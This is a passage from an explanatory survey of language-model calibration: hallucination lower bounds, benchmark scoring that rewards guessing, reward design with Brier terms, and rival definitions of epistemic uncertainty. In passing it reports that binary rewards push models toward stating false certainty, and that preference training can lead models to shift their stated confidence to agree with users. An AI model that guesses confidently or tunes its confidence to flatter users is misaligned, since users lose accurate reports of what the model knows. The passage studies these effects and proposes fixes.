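The mixture is half true and half false, so twice the judging error equals r + s, where r is the share of true statements the judge rejects and s is the share of false statements it accepts.

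1. The judge accepts s × E falsehoods, and the model gives each of them a probability above 1/E. So the model generates one of them with a probability of at least s.
2. Rejected statements make up a share r of the training text, so the model generates statements below the threshold with a probability of at least r − δ. At most V/E of that can go to true statements, since there are only V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E. The rest, at least r − δ − V/E, goes to falsehoods.
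3. Adding the two parts gives the inequality.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, a model might give each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364 and the judge rejects every date, including the right one. Its error rate is 50%, V/E is 1/364 and δ is zero, so the bound on the generation error is 99.7%. The model generates a wrong date 364 times out of 365, which is also 99.7%.

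In this example, a probability of 1/365 for each date is correct given no information about the person. The overconfidence appears when the system draws one date at random and states it without qualification. The system imitates human writing, and people who write down birthdays usually state them this way.

### Facts that appear once

To turn this into a rate, we need to know how often a question will concern a fact missing from the training text. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) estimate this from the share of observations that occur exactly once, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a text mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's six times, Marie Curie's twice, and two obscure people's once each. If we remove one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the other nine don't include that birthday. So about 20% of future mentions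 should concern someone whose birthday isn't in the text.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20% of the birthday mentions in the training data are the only mention of that person's birthday, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. This assumes that each person's birthday is asked about as often as the training data mentions it. The model would make far fewer errors on questions about Einstein, and far more on questions about people picked at random from a phone book.

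With N training examples, the exact bound is 20% minus δ, 2/364 and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N. If δ is zero, the bound is 7.7% for a million examples and 18.0% for a hundred million. Kalai and colleagues also describe a method with δ at zero and an error rate close to the share of facts seen once, so nobody could prove a much higher bound from the same premises.

### What the bound assumes

The facts have to be arbitrary, meaning that no pattern in the data would let a model work them out. Sums don't qualify, since they follow rules. Kalai and Vempala also point out that most published articles are mentioned more than once in the training text, so their bound doesn't explain why models have been notorious for inventing references. Those errors must have other causes, such as limits on what a network can store.

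Some errors come from a poor model, and a better method can avoid them. Counting letters follows a rule, but when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spelled the word out and correctly counted one.

The theorem also assumes that the training text is true and that questions come from the same source as the text. Both assumptions fail in practice, but Kalai and colleagues expect violations to raise the error rate, so the lower bound should still hold.

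The premise about δ is more important. If δ isn't zero, we could lower the log loss by multiplying the probabilities of all statements above the threshold by some common factor and rescaling so that everything adds up to one. A model at the minimum of log loss can't be improved this way, so its δ should be small. This argument doesn't apply to a model that has been trained on something else after pretraining.

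A system that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. This is consistent with the theorem because such a system has a large δ. If the training text abstains on 10% of birthday questions and the system abstains on all of them, δ is 0.9 and the bound falls below zero. Kalai and colleagues note that anyone could build a system that never hallucinates by combining a database of answers with a calculator and having it abstain on everything else.

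*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* uses "calibrated" in a special sense, in which a calibrated model generates each kind of statement about as often as the training text does. A system that abstains on exactly the birthdays it never saw would not be calibrated in this sense, but its users would have no reason to call it overconfident. Kalai and Vempala themselves say that hallucination is not inevitable. They show that pretraining alone won't remove it, and that a later step has to teach the model to abstain more often than the people who wrote its training text.

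### Marking that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, falls short of correcting overconfidence partly because of how developers score their tests. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, a model that is 60% sure of an answer gains 0.6 points on average by guessing instead of abstaining. Guessing never scores worse than abstaining, however unsure the model is.

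They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.75, this formula gives a penalty of 3 points, though the paper prints 2. A guess at 60% confidence then scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, while abstaining scores 0. By the abstention rule given earlier, this penalty makes t the confidence at which answering and abstaining have the same average score.

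Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades answers on a ten-point scale, and the grading guide suggests that an admission of ignorance may score below a fair answer with some made-up facts. A model trained to abstain properly will therefore score lower than an otherwise identical model that always guesses. Adding a few special tests for hallucination doesn't change this much, so Kalai and colleagues want to change how the main benchmarks are marked.

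Stating the penalty alone is probably not enough. In the experiments by Wang, Zhou and colleagues described earlier, models told of penalties of up to 100 points still answered almost everything. The new marking would have to affect how developers train models as well as how they test them.

### What rewards do to probabilities

In preference training, people compare pairs of answers, a separate network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the language model to produce answers that this network rates highly. Developers also train models on mathematics and programming tasks, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Both methods are kinds of reinforcement learning, and neither uses a proper score.

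Suppose answer A has a 60% chance of being right and answer B has a 40% chance. A model minimizes its expected log loss by giving them probabilities of 60% and 40%. If the model instead earns a reward of 1 for each right answer and outputs A with probability a, its average reward is 0.6a + 0.4(1 − a), which is highest when a is 1. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model towards always answering A, just as absolute error pushes a forecaster towards 100% in the rain example. Developers often limit this effect by adding a penalty for moving away from the pretrained model.

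OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which Kalai and Vempala reprint, fit this account. The pretrained model's probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but noticeably less so after reinforcement learning. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, describe the same pattern more generally, with calibration getting worse even when accuracy improves. They add that assistants are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's, and that preference training can lead models to adjust their confidence to agree with the user.

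Some studies have found that, after preference training, the confidence a model states in words is better calibrated than its internal probabilities. Anyone reporting the effect of post-training on calibration therefore has to specify which of the two they measured.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A right-or-wrong reward doesn't depend on stated confidence at all, so nothing in it keeps that confidence accurate. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tried making the reward depend on it. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q, and the reward is

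c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the rewards are as follows:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

The model maximizes its average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right. An answer with probability p of being right, stated with confidence p, receives an average reward of p². An answer that is certainly wrong, stated with 0% confidence, therefore receives no reward, even though its Brier score is perfect.

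Log loss would not work here, although it is also a proper score. If it replaced the Brier score, a model that gave an answer with a 60% chance of being right, and honestly reported 60% confidence, would earn 0.6 − 0.67 = −0.07 on average. It would earn 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Honest answers earn more than that only when their chance of being right is above about 65%. The Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty never exceeds 1.

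Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the evidence. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on other sets | ECE on other sets |
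|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, the ECE equals the error rate on both kinds of test (1 − 0.63 = 0.37 and 1 − 0.539 = 0.46), as it would for a model that always stated 100% confidence. The trained model's stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

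The Brier term nearly removed the calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. On other questions the error was still 0.21, which is large, though somewhat worse calibration is expected under distribution shift.

The training reward seems to affect calibration more than prompting the model to analyse its uncertainty. When the researchers gave this prompt to the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards, its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Training a second copy of the network to predict whether the first one's answers were right worked much better, with an ECE of 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other datasets, but this requires running two large models.

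### Measurements of current models

Developers have mostly stopped publishing calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found that none included calibration results, although all covered dozens of other tests. Much of the detailed evidence therefore comes from outside researchers working with open models, which are usually smaller than the leading commercial ones.

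Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen reasoning model on 1,500 short factual questions. They measured confidence in three ways: by asking the model for a number, by reading the probability it gave to "true" when asked to check its answer, and by drawing 16 answers and counting how many agreed. Their calibration error squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging, which gives large gaps extra weight. It was 0.78 for stated confidence, 0.70 for the true-or-false check and 0.25 for agreement. Stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one only 56% of the time, compared with 82.5% for agreement and 50% for guessing.

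Stated confidence was close to 100% for almost every answer, including answers that contradicted each other. The confidence in the different answers to one question should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 500 percentage points on average.

Agreement between the model's answers was a better calibrated measure of confidence, but it was still inconsistent. Suppose one question asks where a film's director was born, and an easier version supplies the director's name. Anyone who gets the first question right for the right reasons can also answer the easier one, so confidence in the easier one should be at least as high. It was lower on 31% of such pairs. Either the model has no consistent set of beliefs or agreement between its answers is a poor measure of them, and the test can't fully distinguish these explanations.

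Before post-training, pretrained models often have well-calibrated answer probabilities. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) asked whether this calibration reflects what a model knows or only how hard a question looks. They compared versions of the same model, saved at different points in pretraining, on questions that one version got right and another got wrong. If confidence depended only on the question, it would be the same for both versions.

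On a set of *Jeopardy!* questions, Marin 8B's confidence was higher for right answers than for wrong ones 88.6% of the time overall, but only 76.0% of the time on the selected questions. Fine-tuning the model to state its confidence, using the tested versions themselves, raised the second figure to 82.5%. For comparison, always trusting the later version over the earlier one scored 78.3% on another quiz set. The model's confidence seems to reflect its knowledge to some extent, but a good part of its apparent calibration comes from recognising which questions are easy or hard.

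Agents add the problem of combining confidence over many steps. Suppose an agent takes ten steps, states 90% confidence at each, and is right 90% of the time at each. If all its mistakes fall in the same tenth of its runs, 90% of runs contain no mistake. If mistakes are independent, 35% of runs contain none. If every run has exactly one mistake, no run is free of them. The agent is perfectly calibrated at each step in all three cases, so calibration at each step doesn't determine how often a whole run succeeds.

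*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point formally and measures it on four models in tasks of up to 50 steps. Mistakes at different steps were related. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence late in the runs, when an agent may be about to hand over its result.

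### Evidence that models can do better

A model's internal state can contain information about its errors that isn't visible in its answers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for measuring uncertainty in language models, gives an example in which a very small model was asked a mathematics question. Its sampled answers all gave the same wrong result, so a method based on agreement would report high confidence, but the network's internal state was close to a pattern associated with uncertainty.

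Extracting such information is harder than showing that it exists. Damani and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the final layer of their right-or-wrong model to predict whether its answers were right. The classifier ranked right answers above wrong ones 55% of the time on HotpotQA and 53% elsewhere, hardly better than chance. Fine-tuning a second network raised these figures to 66% and 58%.

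The best evidence against a general claim of overconfidence comes from forecasting. In a Metaculus forecasting contest, a team of the ten best bots competed with ten professional forecasters. Metaculus uses a logarithmic score, so a team that was often confidently wrong would lose heavily. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, far too little to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by 20 points. The Forecasting Research Institute announced a similar result on a separate benchmark in July 2026, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

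Makers build these bots for contests with a proper score, and the team included only those with the best results, so they are not typical language models. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points per question, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. A good overall score also doesn't prove good calibration, because a forecaster who is better at telling cases apart can score well despite being somewhat overconfident. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with one of the companies building such bots, describes them as close to the best humans but still "sometimes too confident in their reasoning", a fault it also attributes to human forecasters.

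## Epistemic uncertainty and why it is hard to define and train

One remedy for overconfidence would be a network that estimates the epistemic uncertainty in each forecast, meaning the part that comes from ignorance. Researchers have a standard formula for this part, but they disagree about whether the formula measures the right thing. Training a network to estimate it is also hard, because no loss computed on ordinary training data rewards an accurate estimate.

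### Splitting the entropy

The formula builds on entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Entropy is also the expected log loss of a forecaster who reports the true probabilities. For a fair coin, this loss is 0.69 nats, which equals 1 bit.

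A Bayesian learner has one forecast from each theory and an average of them all. The standard decomposition is

entropy of the averaged forecast = average entropy of the theories' forecasts + mutual information.

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy on the right counts as aleatoric, because it would remain even if the learner found out which theory was true. The mutual information between theory and outcome counts as epistemic, because it is the average amount by which finding out the true theory would reduce the entropy. Here are the values, in bits, for the two coins and for the slot machine that pays out on either 20% or 60% of plays.

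| Situation | Forecast | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Trick coin, before the first toss | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Slot machine, before the first play | 30% | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Slot machine, after one win | 40% | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Slot machine, after two wins | 50% | 1 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The coins have the same forecast and total uncertainty, but the formula splits that total in opposite ways. Most of the uncertainty about the slot machine is aleatoric, since a player who knew its type would still be unsure of each play. The first win raises the epistemic term because it makes the two types equally likely. A loss would have lowered the term to 0.06. On average over wins and losses, one play lowers the term from 0.10 to 0.08.

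### Rival definitions

*Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) collects definitions of epistemic uncertainty that contradict each other on a simple case. In this case, a learner has narrowed down the chance of a yes-or-no outcome to two values, 0% and 100%, as with the trick coin.

Mutual information measures epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between plausible theories, and by that measure it is at its maximum here. Some researchers instead count how many theories remain plausible. By that standard, epistemic uncertainty is close to zero, because the learner has ruled out every chance of heads except two. Others define it by how far an input lies from the training data, so it depends on how many similar inputs the learner has seen rather than on what the learner believes.

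If a player knows nothing about a coin, so that every chance of heads from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the forecast is 50%, as it was for the trick coin. The average entropy over all those chances is 0.72 bits, which leaves only 0.28 bits of mutual information. By the standard formula, this player is less ignorant than one who has ruled out all but two possibilities. That seems wrong if ignorance means how much there is to learn about the coin, but it is reasonable if ignorance means how much knowing the coin's true chance of heads would improve predictions of the next toss.

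Definitions of aleatoric uncertainty conflict too. Suppose someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve. More data will never make the line fit, so some researchers count the error as irreducible and therefore aleatoric. Others call it reducible, because a more flexible model would remove it.

In practice, estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty often measure nearly the same thing. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a comparison by Mucsányi and others, which found rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999 between the two estimates across a wide range of methods. The aleatoric estimates were also about as good as the epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs, which researchers usually treat as an epistemic task. The fault could lie with the estimators rather than the concepts, since a network with high epistemic uncertainty about an input will also estimate the randomness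 of the outcome poorly.

Kirchhof and colleagues think the distinction between reducible and irreducible uncertainty works especially poorly for conversation. The ambiguity in a user's question is irreducible if the assistant can only answer, but reducible if it can ask what the user meant.

### Starting from a decision

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2025) argues that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" can't cover all the quantities researchers want to discuss. It proposes starting from a decision and its losses, and defining a person's uncertainty as the loss she expects, given her current beliefs, from the best action open to her.

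This definition gives the variance when the decision is to name a number and the loss is squared error, and the entropy when the decision is to issue a forecast and the loss is log loss. Other decisions give other measures. In the umbrella example, suppose carrying an umbrella needlessly has a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one has a loss of 0.9. The uncertainty then peaks at 0.09 when the chance of rain is 10%, where the two actions are equally good. At 50% it is only 0.05, because she will carry the umbrella anyway and there is a 50% chance she won't need it.

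The reducible part of uncertainty is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty that would remain after unlimited new data. Computing it requires specifying the loss, the learning method, and the policy for collecting data. Suppose a player has to call one toss and loses 1 point if she is wrong. Her uncertainty, measured as expected loss, is 0.5 for a fair coin and also for a trick coin that always lands on the same side, if she doesn't know which side. If she can first toss the same coin as often as she likes, all of that uncertainty is reducible for the trick coin and none of it for the fair one. If she can only toss some other coin, none of it is reducible for either coin.

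On this view, mutual information is only the learner's estimate of how much unlimited data would reduce the entropy, and the estimate can be far off when the learner has seen little data. Before her first play, the slot-machine player expects unlimited plays to reduce the entropy of her forecast by 0.10 bits. If her machine is generous, they will instead raise the entropy from 0.88 to 0.97 bits, because she will end up certain that each play is close to a coin toss. Since nobody can collect unlimited data, Bickford Smith and colleagues see more practical value in estimating how much a limited amount would reduce the entropy.

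### Ignorance that more data cannot remove

Many researchers define epistemic uncertainty as whatever more data would remove, without saying how that data would be collected. Kendall and Gal (2017) called it "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) describes this as the most cited definition in research on uncertainty in deep learning, and gives a case in which it contradicts the standard formula.

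In Young's case, an input X is either 0 or 1, and a hidden bit J is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At X = 0, every label is a fair coin toss independent of J. At X = 1, the label always equals J. All the training data come from X = 0, and the learner must predict a label at X = 1.

The training labels carry no information about J, so the right forecast at X = 1 is 50% whether the learner has seen ten examples or ten million. A learner who knew J would be certain of the label, so the aleatoric term is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit. By the formula, all of the uncertainty is epistemic. A single label from X = 1 would remove it, but no amount of training data reduces it.

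A self-driving car trained only in San Francisco could be uncertain about whether its brakes lock on ice. Another million miles on dry roads wouldn't resolve that uncertainty, but driving on one icy street would.

Young's inconsistency theorem is that no classification of uncertainty can satisfy both of these conditions:

1. Epistemic uncertainty equals the mutual information term.
2. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that vanishes with more training data.

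The proof applies both conditions to the bit of uncertainty in the example. The first condition makes the whole bit epistemic and leaves nothing aleatoric. Under the second condition, the bit is not epistemic, because it never vanishes. If all uncertainty is either aleatoric or epistemic, the bit must then be aleatoric, which contradicts the first condition.

Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts. The aleatoric part would remain even if the learner knew the true theory. The sample-reducible part disappears with unlimited data from the same source. The mechanism-reducible part disappears only with data from a different source. If we add noise to the example, so that the label at X = 1 matches J only 90% of the time, the total uncertainty of 1 bit is 0.47 bits aleatoric, 0.53 bits mechanism-reducible and 0 bits sample-reducible.

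The problem is almost as bad for a long time if the training source produces X = 1 rarely, rather than never as in the example. If one training case in a thousand comes from X = 1 and its label is noiseless, there is a 37% chance that X = 1 doesn't appear in the first thousand cases. So an average of 0.37 bits remains after a thousand cases, and it takes about 4,600 cases to reduce that to 0.01. Young proves similar bounds for noisy labels, where the amount of data needed is inversely proportional to how often X = 1 appears.

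New data can create epistemic uncertainty. Take two independent fair bits, J and Y, and a sensor that shows whether they match. Before an observer reads the sensor, learning J wouldn't help them predict Y, so the mutual information between J and Y is 0 and the uncertainty about Y counts as aleatoric. After they read it, learning J would reveal Y, so the same one bit of uncertainty counts as epistemic. An assistant's clarifying question similarly makes an uncertainty removable without yet removing it.

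One reply is that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data, not just by more data of the same kind. In the "kichwa" example, reading more English would never settle the question, but a dictionary is data too. Young accepts that this removes the contradiction. If any data can count, the second condition amounts to the first. But reducibility then depends on which data someone can collect, which is the point of the threefold division.

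Young adds that engineers act on the narrower definition even if few would defend it. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more data from the usual source. Researchers also test estimates of epistemic uncertainty by checking that they shrink as the dataset grows, and at least one popular method has the shrinkage built into its formula. In Young's example, such a system would keep paying for labels that are worth nothing. (The idea that reducibility and source are separate matters is older, as Young acknowledges. The new part is the proof that the common formula and the common definition can't both hold.)

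Checking calibration doesn't reveal the problem, because 50% is the correct forecast at X = 1 when averaged over both values of the hidden bit. Young also proves that disagreement between separately trained networks doesn't reliably track this uncertainty.

### Why no loss rewards an honest report

Even if everyone agreed on a definition of epistemic uncertainty, we would still have to train a network to report it. One way is evidential deep learning, a family of methods that train a network to output a second-order distribution directly. For a yes-or-no question, the network outputs two positive numbers, α and β, which define a beta distribution over the chance of "yes". The mean, α/(α + β), is the forecast, and for a given mean the distribution narrows as α + β grows. With α = β = 1, the forecast is 50% and every chance from 0% to 100% is equally likely. With α = β = 50, the forecast is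 still 50%, but about 95% of the probability lies between 40% and 60%.

Choosing a loss is difficult because a training example contains an outcome but never the true chance of that outcome. Many evidential methods compute the ordinary loss for each possible forecast and average it over the second-order distribution. Suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. A second-order distribution with all its probability on 70% has an average log loss of 0.611, while one split equally between 60% and 80% has an average log loss of 0.636. This average is linear in the second-order distribution and can't be lower than the lowest loss of any single forecast, so it is always minimised by a point mass, which puts all the probability on the forecast with the lowest loss.

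The network therefore minimises this loss by reporting complete certainty. After one toss that lands heads, it does best to report that the coin is certain to land heads every time. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) proved that this happens with standard losses such as log loss and the Brier score, whatever the number of examples.

Other evidential methods average the forecasts before computing the loss. This removes the reward for false certainty, but the loss then depends only on the average, so it doesn't favour any particular spread. Beta distributions with α = 0.7 and β = 0.3, with α = 7 and β = 3, and with α = 700 and β = 300 all have a mean of 70%. They have the same loss on any outcome, although they range from near-total ignorance to near-certainty about the probability. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential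 Deep Learning Methods?*, prove that the loss doesn't determine a unique best spread for classification or for the usual method of predicting quantities. For counts, such as monthly accidents, the loss does determine the spread, but it selects the one that best matches the shape of the data, which need not reflect the network's epistemic uncertainty.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) concluded that no loss seems to make honest reporting the best strategy for second-order distributions, as proper scoring rules do for ordinary forecasts. In the two-coin example, someone who knows that the coin is fair and someone who knows that it is a trick coin both expect heads with a probability of 50%. If each report is scored on one toss, both people expect the same loss from any given report. The best report for one is therefore also the best for the other, so no loss can make honesty the only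 best strategy for both.

The paper also states a stronger theorem, that if a loss meets certain conditions, honesty cannot even be one of several best strategies. This theorem seems too strong. For yes-or-no outcomes, the Brier score of the averaged forecast meets one set of these conditions, yet an honest report minimises it, as does every other report with the same average. The weaker result is enough to rule out training a network on single labels to reveal its ignorance.

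Bengs and colleagues infer that learning about one's own ignorance is necessarily Bayesian. There is no true second-order distribution to collect examples from, so the learner has to start from a prior, and its reported ignorance partly depends on that prior.

### Evidential deep learning in experiments

Evidential methods usually penalize the network for outputting a distribution far from uniform, with a weight λ that the engineer picks. This penalty keeps the network from outputting complete certainty, but it also makes the network's estimate of its epistemic uncertainty depend on λ.

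Bengs and colleagues simulated coin tosses and computed the second-order distribution with the lowest penalised loss. They measured its entropy over 1,000 equal intervals of the chance of heads, so complete ignorance is 9.97 bits and complete certainty is 0. After only ten tosses of a fair coin, the entropy was 0 bits with λ = 0.00001 and 7.38 bits with λ = 0.1. The next table gives the results after 100,000 tosses, for a fair coin and for one that lands heads 5% of the time. The last row shows the result of applying Bayes' rule to the same number of tosses, with every chance of heads equally likely at the start.

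| Penalty strength λ | Fair coin | 5% coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 1.55 |
| 0.5 | 2.73 | 2.71 |
| 1 | 3.22 | 3.21 |
| 10 | 4.87 | 4.85 |
| Bayes' rule | 2.71 | 1.51 |

The penalised loss gives almost the same ignorance for both coins. It should be lower for the 5% coin, because the frequency of heads varies less by chance when heads are rare, so the tosses determine that coin's chance of heads more precisely. A penalty strength λ of about 0.5 is right for the fair coin, and about 0.1 for the 5% coin. An engineer would therefore need to know the chance of heads to choose λ, but that is what the learner is trying to find out.

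Jürgens and colleagues tested whole networks. As a standard of comparison, they used the spread of forecasts that an ordinary network produces when retrained on many fresh datasets of the same size. They call this choice pragmatic and don't claim that the spread is the true epistemic uncertainty, but it does at least reflect how much a forecast depends on the particular training sample.

Jürgens and colleagues tested evidential networks on predicting a yes-or-no outcome from one number, with a true chance that varied smoothly between 50% and 90%. They got a reference spread by training an ordinary network on each of 100 fresh datasets, then compared it with the spread that evidential networks estimated from a single dataset. When the loss was averaged over forecasts and had no penalty, the networks' estimates of uncertainty were close to zero, and α and β were still growing after 15,000 passes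 through the data. When the forecasts were averaged first, 40 runs on the same 1,000 examples, differing only in their random starting points, gave widely different values of α and β. A penalty made training more stable, but the estimated spread still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no training data. Changing the penalty's strength over a wide range made no noticeable difference to this mismatch.

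Jürgens and colleagues explain that the penalty in effect sets an uncertainty budget for the whole training set, and λ determines its size. The reported amounts of uncertainty therefore have no meaning on their own. Their order may still be useful, since evidential methods often detect unfamiliar inputs well, which only requires giving those inputs higher values than familiar ones. A threshold such as "abstain when epistemic uncertainty exceeds 0.2" requires the amounts themselves to be right.

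### Two labels for each input

All these negative results concern training with one label per input. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) avoid them by collecting two independent labels for each input and training the network to predict the pair.

Two labels per input separate fair coins from trick coins, just as they separate ambiguous X-rays from clear ones. Suppose a network can recognise fair coins in photographs but can't tell two-headed coins from two-tailed ones. Two tosses of the same coin agree half the time if the coin is fair and every time if it is a trick coin. A network trained with log loss on pairs of tosses has to learn this difference to reach the minimum loss.

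The pairs also measure how large the difference is. A coin with a chance p of heads lands heads twice with probability p². Averaging over all the coins that the network treats alike gives

P(two heads) − P(heads)² = variance of the true chance of heads among those coins.

For fair coins this variance is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and for trick coins it is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. The variance equals the grouping loss, which we can only bound from below if we have one label per input. Johnson and colleagues call a model second-order calibrated if its forecast and its reported variance are both correct for the inputs it treats alike. They prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs of labels, so the standard tools for calibration apply.

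The paper's title comes from a comparison with students. A student who already knows the answer gains nothing by looking at a neighbour's answer. Similarly, we can test the network by showing it one label and checking whether its forecast for the other changes. After seeing one head, the network keeps its forecast of a second head at 50% for a fair coin and raises it to 100% for a trick coin.

This check also works for text, where an answer can have a low probability just because there are many ways to phrase it. Suppose someone asks about a digit of π, and a tenth of all answers about even digits are "That's an even number". A network that has learned that the digit is even gives this sentence a probability of 10%, whether or not its input includes another answer. A network that treats even and odd as equally likely gives it 5% at first, and 10% when its input includes the same sentence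 as someone else's answer. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 1 for the first network and 0.5 for the second. Johnson and colleagues prove that, if a network is calibrated on pairs, the share of its answers that an expert would never give is at most one minus the average ratio. Here the bound for the second network is 50%, which is how often the sentence would be false.

They trained a small language model on this task and sampled 120 answers for each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false answers was usually slightly below the bound. Filtering by the ratio also kept more answers, with fewer false ones among them, than filtering by the answer's probability or by agreement between samples. But the ratio sometimes rose above 1, which can't happen with a calibrated model, and on rare malformed answers it reached 10,000 or more. The premise that a model is calibrated over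 all possible pairs of sentences is demanding, and this model didn't fully meet it even on a small, artificial task.

Their test on images used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. With so many labels per photograph, the researchers could compare each method's reported variance with the squared gap between its forecast and the share of people who chose each label. They also built a harder version by scrambling the middle of each picture and adding classes. SNGP, in the table, is a network design meant to be sensitive to how far an input lies from the training data.

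| Method | Reported | Actual | Reported, harder version | Actual, harder version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |
| Eight separately trained networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP, single labels | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| SNGP, paired labels | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

The last two rows are the fairest comparison because both versions have the same design and were trained with two labels per picture. The single-label version used each label as a separate example. Both versions classified 94.9% of the ordinary pictures correctly, but only the one trained on pairs had uncertainty estimates that were about right. The eight separate networks' uncertainty estimates were no higher on the harder pictures than on the ordinary ones, although their error nearly tripled.

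Johnson and colleagues also applied the method to actions. In a simulated world, experts crossed a frozen lake and always knew where the unsafe patch of ice was, but the network that imitated them received this location only half the time. When the location was hidden, plain imitation could produce a route across the patch. A second expert's path would give some information about the patch's location, so the ratio was low for risky routes, and the filter rejected them in favour of safe ones.

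### More than two labels

Two labels per input determine the average and the variance of the true chances, but not their whole distribution. Suppose that in one group of coins, half have a 25% chance of heads and half have a 75% chance. In another group, three quarters are fair, an eighth have two heads and an eighth have two tails. Both groups have an average of 50% and a variance of 0.0625, so tossing each coin twice gives the same distribution of results in both. But the average entropy of a coin's toss is 0.81 bits in the first group and 0.75 bits in the second, and only the second contains coins whose tosses are certain.

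Ahdritz and colleagues generalise the method to any number of labels, k. A model is calibrated at order k if it correctly predicts the distribution of sets of k labels among the inputs it treats alike. Order 1 is ordinary calibration. As k grows, the condition approaches full higher-order calibration, with an error proportional to 1/√k.

The number of labels needed per input depends on how uncertainty is measured. With the measure that corresponds to the Brier score, the aleatoric part for a yes-or-no outcome is proportional to the average of p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a yes. This average is half the rate at which two labels for the same input disagree, so two labels are enough. Shannon entropy, which the standard decomposition uses, requires more. The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of labels per input, because the simplest procedure needs more data as the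 number of possible label sequences increases. With ten classes, there are 100 sequences of two labels and 100,000 of five.

As with ordinary calibration, a model can meet these conditions and still be uninformative. If it treats all coins alike and correctly predicts that half have two heads and half have two tails, it is perfectly calibrated at every order. Its epistemic uncertainty is accurate but as large as possible.

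Paired labels don't solve Young's problem either. If all the pairs come from X = 0, they contain no information about labels at X = 1. The guarantees for paired labels hold on average over inputs from the source that supplied the pairs. Paired labels can measure how much the true chances vary among the familiar inputs that a network fails to distinguish.

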